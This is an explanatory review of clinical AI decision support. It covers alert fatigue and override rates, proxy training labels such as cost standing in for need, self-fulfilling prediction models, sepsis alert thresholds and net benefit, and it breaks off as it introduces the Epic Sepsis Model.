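# Clinical AI decision support and its users: mismatched goals, workflow and local context

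## What clinical decision support does and the ways it can miss its users' goals

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician advice about that patient. The advice may be a warning that two medicines interact, a percentage risk of kidney failure, a list of possible diagnoses or a suggested dose. Most of it appears inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians record and read patient information. Older systems apply rules that experts wrote. An AI-CDSS learns its advice from data, usually the records of earlier patients.

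Hospitals install these systems to meet a specific clinical goal, such as treating infections sooner or preventing harmful prescriptions. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, note that decision support often has no meaningful effect on the outcomes it targets. Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, cite two reviews of randomised trials which found that AI-based tools often had modest effects on patients. Inaccurate predictions explain only part of these results. Much also depends on when the advice arrives, who receives it and whether that person can act on it.

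### Where the software enters a consultation

A seventy-year-old woman who arrives in an emergency department with a fever and some confusion may have sepsis, which is organ failure caused by an infection and can kill within hours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians who deal with sepsis and divided diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding.

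The physician begins with the history and the record. A language model, a program that produces text in response to text, could already help here by summarizing the woman's past admissions. The physician then considers pneumonia, a urinary infection, sepsis from either, a stroke, and a side effect of a new medicine. A ranked list of diagnoses belongs at this step, because its main use is to bring up a possibility the physician has overlooked. Next the physician orders tests. A blood culture, the reference test for sepsis, takes at least eight hours, so the physician usually has to decide before the result arrives whether to treat, gather more information, or wait and see how the illness develops.

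A risk score can run in the background throughout. The program uses the vital signs and laboratory values in the EHR to calculate a number that represents the chance of sepsis, and displays it beside the woman's name. If the number passes a set threshold, the system sends someone an alert. The last step is treatment. When the physician orders an antibiotic, a rule-based check compares it with the woman's allergies and other medicines, and a warning interrupts the order if there is a conflict. A language model's comment could also appear here, for instance that the draft plan doesn't account for weak kidneys.

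The same content can be useful at one step but not at another. One clinician told Zhang and colleagues that a simple reminder to consider sepsis would be useful, but was not sure that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision.

Three measures describe how well an alert sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Suppose 1,000 patients come through the department and 50 of them have sepsis. At one threshold, the system flags 40 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950. Sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, but only 40 of the 230 alerts are correct, so PPV is 17%. A higher threshold might flag 25 of the 50 and 38 of the others. PPV would rise to 40%, but the system would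 miss half of the sepsis cases.

Clinicians know that no setting removes that trade-off. An anaesthetist in one of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed said that people tire of the alerts if the threshold is too low, and complications develop if it is too high.

### Users, and others with a stake in the system

A decision support tool rarely has only one user. Users in the 21 studies reviewed by Parsons and colleagues include emergency physicians, intensive care doctors, anaesthetists, nurses, pharmacists and members of the rapid response teams that go to hospital patients whose condition is getting worse. Often the person who reads the advice cannot act on it alone. With one sepsis tool, a rapid response nurse had to pass the warning to emergency physicians, who saw stable vital signs and no reason to treat the patient. Users can also want opposite things from the same tool.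 A nurse in another study complained of doctors who were too keen to send patients home, and hoped that a risk score would help nurses justify keeping them in hospital.

People and organisations other than the users also have goals. The woman with the fever wants to recover, and may also want to go home tonight. Hospital managers may care about deaths, length of stay and cost, and about having a record that staff answered each alert. An insurer wants to contain spending. A vendor wants to sell one product to many hospitals with little adaptation to each. These goals often overlap with good care, but they can lead to designs that serve bedside clinicians less well. At the hospital where Zhang and colleagues held their interviews, policy required nurses to respond to every sepsis alert. They could choose a stock answer such as "treatments already initiated", or silence the alert for a short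 while, after which it fired again. This policy gives the hospital documentation but adds to the nurses' work.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A system can miss the clinical goal because its model was trained to predict the wrong target. Hospitals do not record which patients would benefit from earlier treatment, so developers train the model to predict something the record does contain, called the target variable. They might choose the billing code for sepsis that staff attach when a patient leaves. This code is a proxy label, a recorded stand-in for what the developers care about. The model may predict the code very well and still be poor at finding the patients for whom an early warning would have made a difference.

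In other cases the tool has a reasonable target, but its advice comes at the wrong time, to the wrong person or in a form that nobody can use. An emergency physician told Zhang and colleagues that staff who relied on the sepsis tool would usually be three to four hours behind the diagnoses that people made without it. The model needs vital signs and test results, and many of these are not yet in the computer when a patient is first seen. Physicians described alerts that arrived shortly after they had recorded the diagnosis and ordered the antibiotics. Such an alert can be correct but too late to fit the workflow, which is the order, timing and division of tasks by which care is delivered in a particular place.

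Finally, the advice may assume resources that the site lacks. Parsons and colleagues report that critical care pharmacists who tried an AI tool for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin received recommendations that did not suit the doses available in practice. A site's local context includes its staffing, equipment, medicines, rules, payment arrangements and patients, and a tool developed in one context can require things that another lacks. In *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found this problem in six rural clinics. Local context also includes the time clinicians have, and in several of the reviewed studies they had too little to use the features on offer.

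Tools often have more than one of these faults, but the faults are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A tool with the wrong target needs a new model. Fixing bad timing requires changing when the advice arrives and who receives it, and improving the model's accuracy may not help. Fixing a lack of resources requires adapting the tool locally or investing in the site.

### The history of ignored alerts

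Clinicians were ignoring decision support long before it learned from data. Early diagnostic programs such as QMR, DXplain and Meditel relied on knowledge that experts had compiled by hand. According to Wang and colleagues, these programs covered a limited number of diseases, had rules that were hard to keep up to date, and handled ambiguous cases poorly. The better-documented failure involves simpler software that checks prescriptions and warns of allergies, drug interactions and overdoses.

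Wang and colleagues repeat a figure from a 2010 review, that clinicians ignore up to 96% of alerts. The number is older and narrower than it looks. A review by van der Sijs of work published between 1980 and 2004 gives override rates of 49 to 96%, and its results table traces the upper figure to a study by Weingart and colleagues, *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003). That study covered 3,481 consecutive alerts at five practices that shared one prescribing system, and the 96% applies only to alerts about drug interactions of medium severity. Physicians there also overrode 89% of alerts about high-severity interactions and 91% of those about allergies, so the software did little better with those. At one hospital, by contrast, physicians overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses.

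Newer studies still find that clinicians override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found an override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

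Clinicians often have good reason to override an alert, so these rates don't measure carelessness. Van der Sijs cites two studies in which more than a third of the alerts were false positives. When reviewers checked cases in which Weingart's physicians had overridden a valid alert, they agreed with the physician 95.6% of the time. A patient may have taken the drug combination for years without trouble, or there may be no better medicine. A later American study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and found only 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

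Clinicians' tendency to override alerts is usually explained by alert fatigue, in which too many warnings use up time and attention until clinicians dismiss the important ones along with the trivial. Van der Sijs found alert fatigue to be the main reason for overriding, though as of 2004 nobody had studied it thoroughly. At one hospital, override rates rose from about 50% to 75% over five years, which is consistent with this explanation.

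### Fit, use and performance

A hospital that looks at such figures may decide that its problem is low use and try to increase it. A theory from business research explains why that can backfire. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) argued that a technology improves a person's work only if the person uses it and it fits their tasks. They defined this fit as the degree to which a technology helps a person do the tasks in their job. Fit depends on the task, the technology and the individual together, so nobody can judge it from the software alone.

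According to the review by Parsons and colleagues, clinicians liked percentage risks when deciding which patient to see first, but found them confusing when deciding what to do for one patient. Soon after introducing its delirium tool, an Austrian hospital replaced the percentages with three risk levels, which staff found easier to act on.

Goodhue and Thompson treat performance as the final outcome and use as a step towards it, for two reasons. Employers often make use compulsory, in which case heavy use is no sign of benefit, and more use of an ill-fitting tool can do harm. Goodhue (2007), in *Comment on Benbasat and Barki's "Quo Vadis TAM" article*, illustrates the second reason with US tax inspectors who received a new software package. They liked it and many used it heavily, but overall use was unrelated to their performance. Closer analysis showed that more use of the word processor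 and tax calculator was associated with better performance, and more use of the database and spreadsheet with worse. In medicine, a doctor who cancels a sound prescription because of a false alert has made a medication error while using the system as intended.

Goodhue and Thompson tested the model on more than 600 people in two companies and reported moderate support for it. According to Newcastle University's *Task Technology Fit*, a summary of the theory, fit explained 14% of the variation in performance and use explained 4%. Both shares are small, and people rated their own performance. Staples and Seddon (2004), in *Testing the technology-to-performance chain model*, later found strong support for the effect of fit on performance, both where use was voluntary and where it was mandatory. The mandatory setting resembles that of a nurse who must answer every alert.

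Interview studies depend on users being able to judge how well a tool fits their work, but it is unclear whether they can. Goodhue's *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, a survey of 259 users in nine companies, supports the view that they can. He was more cautious in a 2007 comment, citing production-planning experiments in which people chose an analysis tool that did not suit their task over a decision rule that did. Clinicians' complaints are therefore good evidence of how well a tool fits their work, but weaker evidence of whether patients would do better without it.

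### How researchers study the problem

No single method covers the whole distance from a model's design to a patient's recovery. The main kinds of study answer different questions.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of model design | Compare the target variable with the clinical goal | Does the model predict the right thing? |
| Hospital records | Match scores and alerts with later events | How accurate is the tool here, and how often do staff override it? |
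| Tests of language models | Give a model written patient cases (vignettes) and vary the details | What does the model recommend, and whose priorities does its advice reflect? |
| Observation and interviews | Watch clinicians at work and ask about what they do | Why do staff follow, ignore or work around the tool? |
| Prototype sessions | Have clinicians talk through cases with an unfinished tool | Which forms of advice make sense to them? |
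| Experiments and trials | Compare decisions or outcomes with and without the tool | Does the tool change what clinicians do or how patients fare? |

Studies that combine methods are often the most informative. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers in person on three English cardiology wards. They counted 199 alerts, 69% of which the prescribers overrode, and then interviewed the prescribers. A computer log could have provided the count, but the researchers needed the interviews to learn what prescribers thought of the alerts.

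Studies of AI tools in daily use are still fairly scarce. Parsons and colleagues wanted to review only those, but found too few and widened their search. Of the 21 studies they included, eight examined a tool that clinicians were using on real patients. Most of the others recorded clinicians' opinions of a working prototype they tried on vignettes.

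## How a model's training target departs from the clinical goal

Developers train models on many proxy labels, including the billing code for sepsis, sums of money, prescriptions and earlier clinicians' decisions. Construct validity is how well such a label measures the concept it is supposed to represent, and it is separate from how accurately a model predicts the label.

### Why more data does not close the gap

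Let x stand for everything the model knows about a patient. Let y be the quantity clinicians care about, for instance how ill the patient will be next year, and let y′ be the label that the record offers in its place. A common way to train a model f is to minimise its squared error, the average of (y′ − f(x))². Among patients who share the same x, that average has two parts:

E[(y′ − f(x))² | x] = Var(y′ | x) + (E[y′ | x] − f(x))²

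E[y′ | x] is the mean of the label among those patients, and Var(y′ | x) is the spread around that mean. The choice of f has no effect on the spread, so the error is smallest when f(x) equals E[y′ | x]. Given enough records and a flexible enough model, training converges to that value. Clinicians wanted E[y | x], and the difference between the two is

E[y′ | x] − E[y | x] = E[y′ − y | x]

This expression does not depend on the number of patients in the training data, so more records make the estimate of E[y′ | x] more precise but do not reduce the gap. The same is true when a model is trained with the standard method for yes-or-no labels. Testing the model on new patients does not reveal the gap if the test data use the same label.

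The gap between the training label and the patient's need can be harmless if a clinic only has to rank its patients and the label rises whenever need rises. The ranking will then be right even though the predicted values are wrong. It can fail when the relation between label and need differs between patients.

Suppose a clinic wants to give extra nursing support to the patients who will have the most active chronic conditions next year, but trains its model to predict cost. Anna has two conditions, lives near the hospital and sees specialists often. Each of her conditions leads to about $3,000 of care, so the model predicts $6,000. Ben has three conditions, but he lives far away and loses wages whenever he sees a doctor. Each of his conditions leads to about $1,500 of care, so the model predicts $4,500. Both predictions are correct, but the model ranks Anna above Ben although he is sicker.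 Ben would need at least five conditions to rank above her. This can happen even if the developer leaves out distance and wages, because the model's inputs include Ben's low spending last year.

### Cost as a label for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a commercial product that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, risk tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

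The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. For those above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

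Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The reason, as in the example of Anna and Ben, is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work, and to lower trust and worse treatment within the health system.

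To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which can't be known in advance, so a real model trained on a better label would not raise the share as much.

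A second analysis shows how much the results might change with the label. The researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
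|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others. A buyer who looked only at overall predictive performance would have had little reason to worry about which label a model was trained on, but that choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

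The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The new label changed who would get a high score, but the study did not test whether patients became healthier.

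Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. A clinician who sees one patient's score cannot easily tell that it measures the wrong thing.

Cost was a defensible original label because the programmes were partly meant to save money, sicker patients tend to cost more, and the Society of Actuaries also used cost to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms. The replacement, a count of chronic conditions from hospital records, is also imperfect because it omits undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care.

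### Three prototypes with labels that did not fit

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in a product already on the market. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) asked why developers build such models even when they know the label is wrong. They searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on decision support that draws on free text in EHRs. The search returned 72 records, and ten remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not describe developing such a model.

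For each paper, they worked out what the model would have to predict to meet the clinical goal stated in the introduction, and who or what would have to supply the labels. They then compared this ideal target with the actual one. The two clearly differed in three papers, whose developers had all acknowledged the problem in print.

In *Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria* (2023), Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues wanted to help clinicians in Queensland, Australia, sort ear, nose and throat referral letters into three levels of urgency. Patients in category 1 should have an appointment within a month, and those in category 3 within a year. The clinical goal was to save time and give patients equitable access by applying the state's written criteria consistently. The available labels were the categories clinicians had assigned to 17,378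 past referrals, but these often departed from the criteria. Relabelling them all would have cost too much.

The program assigned each referral a category by comparing the words of the letter with the text of the criteria. The developers used the old categories to choose the best version of the program, though Kernahan and colleagues describe them, slightly inaccurately, as the model's training data. The best version agreed with past clinicians 53.8% of the time. Putting every referral in Category 3 would have agreed about 44% of the time, because that category was so common.

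Agreement with clinicians is an odd measure of equal access. The criteria put every adult with a mass in the head or neck in category 1, and the program did so for all 101 such referrals. Clinicians had put 24 of them in lower categories, so those 24 counted against the program even though it had followed the criteria. Its score may therefore understate how well it served equal access, but there is not enough data to tell. Clinicians also take other illnesses into account, so some of their departures from the criteria may have been sound.

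According to Kernahan and colleagues, the goal of efficiency justified carrying on, because the developers could still show that a computer can do the sorting. The abstract describes a method that automates categorisation "based on clinical prioritization criteria" and reports the 53.8%, but it does not mention that the comparison categories often did not follow those criteria.

In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) set out to find patients whose depression cancer clinics miss, but their label was a diagnosis code for depression within a month of starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Of 16,159 patients, 437 (2.7%) received one. The researchers put depression among people with cancer at up to 20%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study excluded anyone diagnosed with depression in the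 previous year and counted only one month, but the researchers do consider underdiagnosis a serious problem.

If doctors rarely diagnose depression in people who do not have it, the label follows a simple product:

P(diagnosis | x) ≈ P(depression | x) × P(diagnosis | depression, x)

A model trained on diagnoses predicts the chance that a patient has depression multiplied by the chance that a doctor recognises it, and cannot separate the two. It gives low scores to patients who are unlikely to be depressed, but also to those whose depression doctors are likely to miss, whom the tool was meant to find. Non-Hispanic Asian patients, for example, made up 22% of the group but only 13% of those with a diagnosis. The diagnosis codes alone can't show whether they had less depression or doctors recognised it less often.

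The same label also distorts the evaluation. The best model had an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the label scores higher than one without it, and 0.5 is chance. At a cut-off of 3% predicted risk, the model flagged 1,417 of 5,387 test patients, of whom 98 had a diagnosis. Some of the other 1,319 may have had unrecorded depression, but the evaluation counts them all as false alarms.

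de Hond and colleagues also tried antidepressant prescriptions and mental health referrals as labels. Neither solved the problem, and doctors prescribe the same drugs for anxiety. Kernahan and colleagues identify two goals that survived the bad label. One was efficiency, through automatic screening that takes little of a clinician's time. The other was the scientific contribution of applying such a model to a new group of patients. They object that the summary describes a model to identify patients "at risk for depression", when it identifies those likely to get a diagnosis. That objection is only partly fair. The wording they criticise comes from the discussion section, and although the abstract does speak of "depression risk", it also reports the outcome as a diagnosis and asks future researchers to refine the label.

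**Treatment for back pain.** Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging of Patients*, worked towards a tool that would send each patient with low back pain to the most suitable treatment. The training labels were referrals that physician assistants at a Dutch spine centre had made to rehabilitation, anaesthesiology, neurosurgery or a minimal option such as advice. The data did not show whether patients' backs got better, so the model could learn to predict the assistants' referrals but not which treatment was most suitable.

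The substitute goal was to find out whether information from referral letters improved prediction, a technical question that seems to require only that both versions of the model use the same label. With that information, the best model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.355 to 0.535. The researchers conclude in the abstract that such information makes systems more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", which the study could not show. They then say that the models are too inaccurate for clinical use.

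These three cases show that a project can continue despite a known mismatch, and how developers come to set aside the clinical goal to fit the data. They provide almost no evidence of how often this happens. Even if the ten papers were a random sample of all clinical models, three out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The sample was not random, and the papers came from one 18-month period, used one technique and covered different medical problems. The count could also be too low, because Kernahan and colleagues had no access to the datasets and could only detect faults that the papers disclosed. They did not interview the developers, so they had to infer from the published text why each project continued.

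### Predicting an outcome does not show which treatment helps

Even when a label measures exactly what clinicians care about, such as survival, a model trained on it can mislead them. A model trained on past patients learns how long patients like the current one lived under the treatment doctors used to give, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how survival would differ with and without it.

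van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model learns, correctly, that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

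Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. The model predicts 70% survival for the first group and 40% for the second, and the hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Survival in the slow-growing group doesn't change, but in the fast-growing group it falls from 40% to 20%. Meanwhile, the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the tool was working well.

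van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, and prove that it can occur without unusually large treatment effects. The reverse can happen too. If doctors give an effective preventive drug to the patients at highest risk, fewer of them fall ill, the predictions look worse, and the hospital may withdraw a tool that was saving lives.

Checking calibration (whether, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive) does not solve this. In the example, the check would show that something had changed, because only 20% of the fast-growing group now survive. But a tool that helped patients would also become miscalibrated. The paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome.

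The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the paper does not count the patients harmed this way. The mechanism is still plausible wherever doctors withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from people with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If that rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may fall further, and doctors would not learn whether later improvements in the machine might have helped them.

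A prediction can prevent learning even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases in which the patient would have died anyway but the prediction affected how they died. Once doctors have withdrawn treatment, the record cannot show whether the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses a partial solution, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves the model with less data.

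van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate the effect of a treatment directly. These need either large randomised trials or records so complete that no hidden reason for a doctor's choice also affects the outcome. To test a finished tool, they prefer a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and then compares how the patients fare.

Obermeyer's case has the same problem. Care programmes aim to enrol the people who would benefit most, and assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. Even a label that measured need perfectly would depend on that assumption.

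### What a survival reward leaves out

Some systems recommend treatments rather than predict outcomes. The best-known example for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the sequence of actions that leads to the highest total reward. From intensive care records, it learned to suggest doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour step. The reward came only at the end, with plus 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not.

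Survival is a real aim of care, whereas cost is only a proxy for illness, but survival is the only aim in the reward. Suppose one treatment gives an 80% chance of survival but leaves 30% of patients on dialysis, and another gives 79% and leaves 5% on dialysis. Before any discount for time, the expected rewards are 60 and 58 points, so the program ranks the first higher. Many patients and doctors would choose the second. The reward also has no term for pain, weeks on a ventilator, later disability or a patient's wish to avoid aggressive treatment.

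There are good arguments for basing the reward on death alone. Hospitals record death reliably, few people dispute that it matters, and a reward based on blood pressure could favour doses that improve the reading but harm the patient. Adding other aims would require someone to decide how many points a life on dialysis is worth, and patients would disagree, but leaving dialysis out also assigns it a value of zero.

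Learning from past treatment would be difficult even with a better reward. Doctors give more vasopressors to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. If the records omit part of what made those patients look sick, a program can attribute the effect of the illness to the drug.

### Are partial goals a legitimate step?

Developers can reasonably reply that no project achieves everything at once. A tool that only saves time still has value, a technical result may help the next team, and researchers need reports of attempts that fell short. Kernahan and colleagues accept the last point. They also note that the three papers discuss their limitations in detail, and none presents its model as ready for use. The papers are therefore defensible as research, but whether their partial goals justify developing the tools further depends on the case.

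Efficiency is most valuable when existing decisions are good. If clinicians sort referrals inconsistently, a tool that imitates them will reproduce the inconsistency faster. And if they have to check each suggestion because they don't trust the tool, they lose much of the time saved. Kernahan and colleagues found that the papers did not discuss whether efficiency would still be worth having without better decisions. They also worry that, in the longer term, a cheap automated process can entrench old standards and make improvement harder. That is plausible, but their study provides no evidence of it because it did not follow any of its three prototypes into a hospital.

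The technical defence, that two models can be compared fairly if both use the same label, seems stronger, but it assumes that an improvement on the wrong label will carry over to the right one. The back-pain study gives reason to doubt this. The two most useful additions from the letters were whether the referring doctor had asked for anaesthesiology and whether they had asked for rehabilitation. Fudickar and colleagues conclude that the referrer influences where patients go. The model may therefore have become more accurate by learning that physician assistants often grant the request in the letter, which would not necessarily help predict which treatment works.

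Patients' stated goals, such as less pain or better movement, did not help predict the referral. A developer who kept only the inputs that helped predict it would drop these goals from the tool. They might matter a good deal if the model were trained to predict treatment results instead.

### Building the dataset around the goal

Kernahan and colleagues recommend that developers start from the clinical goal, specify the data it requires and then create that dataset. They also want teams to decide in advance what result would count as failure and end the project, and to report a study's scientific contribution separately from its value to clinicians. The advice is sound, but following it takes far more work in some cases than in others.

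The care management algorithm was among the easier ones to fix, because the data for a better label already existed and it was only necessary to choose different columns.

The referral tool would need new labels, and Abdel-Hafez and colleagues were probably right that relabelling every letter was too expensive. At two minutes per letter, 17,378 letters would take about 580 hours of expert time, while a sample of 1,000 would take about 33 hours. That sample might be too small to train a model, but it would be enough to measure how well each version follows the criteria, a measurement the study lacked. Experts would still disagree about some letters. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (2026), a review of language processing for outpatient referrals, notes that manual triage varies with clinical judgement.

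Developers can also train a model to predict something closer to the patient's condition than a past triage decision. *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening* (2025) used family doctors' letters to predict which patients would turn out to have rheumatoid arthritis, osteoarthritis or fibromyalgia. Its models put high-risk patients nearer the front of the queue than the manual system did. A specialist's diagnosis is a better guide to urgency than a triage decision made from the same letter, but only patients who saw a specialist have one.

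For depression, the solution is to ask every patient instead of relying on doctors to notice. *Construction and verification of a depression risk prediction model for cancer survivors* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used national health survey data from 2,279 cancer survivors and counted a score of 10 or more on a standard questionnaire as depression, so the label did not depend on a doctor's attention. But the participants were survivors in the general population, not patients about to start chemotherapy, and a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. *Risk prediction models for depression in cancer survivors* (2025), a review, found that definitions of depression varied widely between studies. A clinic that questioned every patient at the start of treatment might no longer need a model to identify those who were already depressed, only one to predict who would become depressed later.

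Back pain is the hardest case because following patients for a year would show how they fared after the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared after another. Surgeons and rehabilitation centres see different kinds of patients, so a simple comparison of their results would mislead. A dataset that matched the clinical goal would need random assignment to treatments, or records detailed enough to explain why each patient went to surgery or rehabilitation.

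## How an accurate risk score becomes an unhelpful alert

Even when a model accurately estimates the risk of the right outcome, the hospital must decide how high that risk must be before the software alerts someone. The right threshold depends on what the recipient will do about the alert and how they weigh a needless response against a missed case, so a single threshold for all staff is the simplest choice but may not suit everyone.

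### When a risk is high enough to act on

Suppose a clinician can respond to a possible case of sepsis or leave things as they are. If the patient has sepsis, responding brings a benefit B. If not, it does harm H, such as side effects or time taken from someone else. When the probability of sepsis is p, the expected gain from responding is

pB − (1 − p)H

This is above zero, so the clinician should respond, when

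p > H / (H + B)

The best alert threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit (H:B). A nurse whose response is a short visit to the bedside might put H:B at 1:9, and would then want alerts above a risk of 10%. A physician whose response is to start antibiotics and several litres of fluid might put it at 1:4, and would want them above 20%. If a patient's risk is 15% and H counts as one unit, the nurse expects to gain 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.5 units by responding, while the physician expects to lose 0.25. A threshold of 10% sends the physician alerts about patients who are better off without that treatment, and a threshold of 20% misses patients whom the nurse should visit. A threshold of 15% causes some of both problems.

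Patients differ in the same way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The benefit also depends on what the team has already done. If they have started antibiotics, an alert cannot bring them forward, so B is close to zero and the threshold rises towards 100%.

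### One ward, two users

A hypothetical ward treats 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) have sepsis. The alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the other 950. Its positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If staff had already begun treating 24 of the 40, only 16 of the 135 alerts, about 12%, would identify a case of sepsis that staff were not already treating.

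Decision-curve analysis, a method from 2006, measures whether such an alert is worth having. It uses the threshold rule to put true and false alerts on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and pₜ is the user's threshold. The last fraction equals H/B, so multiplying by it converts false alerts into the number of true alerts whose benefit they cancel out. The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, plots the results, and compares them with the results of responding to every patient and to none. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference".

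The table applies the formula to the ward. Each figure is the net number of correct responses per 1,000 patients.

| | Nurse (threshold 10%) | Physician (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 true alerts count | 29.4 | 16.3 |
| Only the 16 new ones count | 5.4 | −7.8 |

Once the known cases are left out, the alert still helps the nurse a little but does the physician more harm than good. Even this estimate overstates the benefit, because it assumes the 24 redundant alerts do no harm, although each one interrupts someone. In general, responding to every alert is better than ignoring them all only if the user's threshold is below the PPV.

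This problem does not show up in a model's AUC, because AUC does not account for harms, benefits or what staff already know. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures and recommends that researchers always report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, alongside AUC and calibration.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

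The best-studied real case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the EHR sold by the American company Epic Systems. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own alert threshold.

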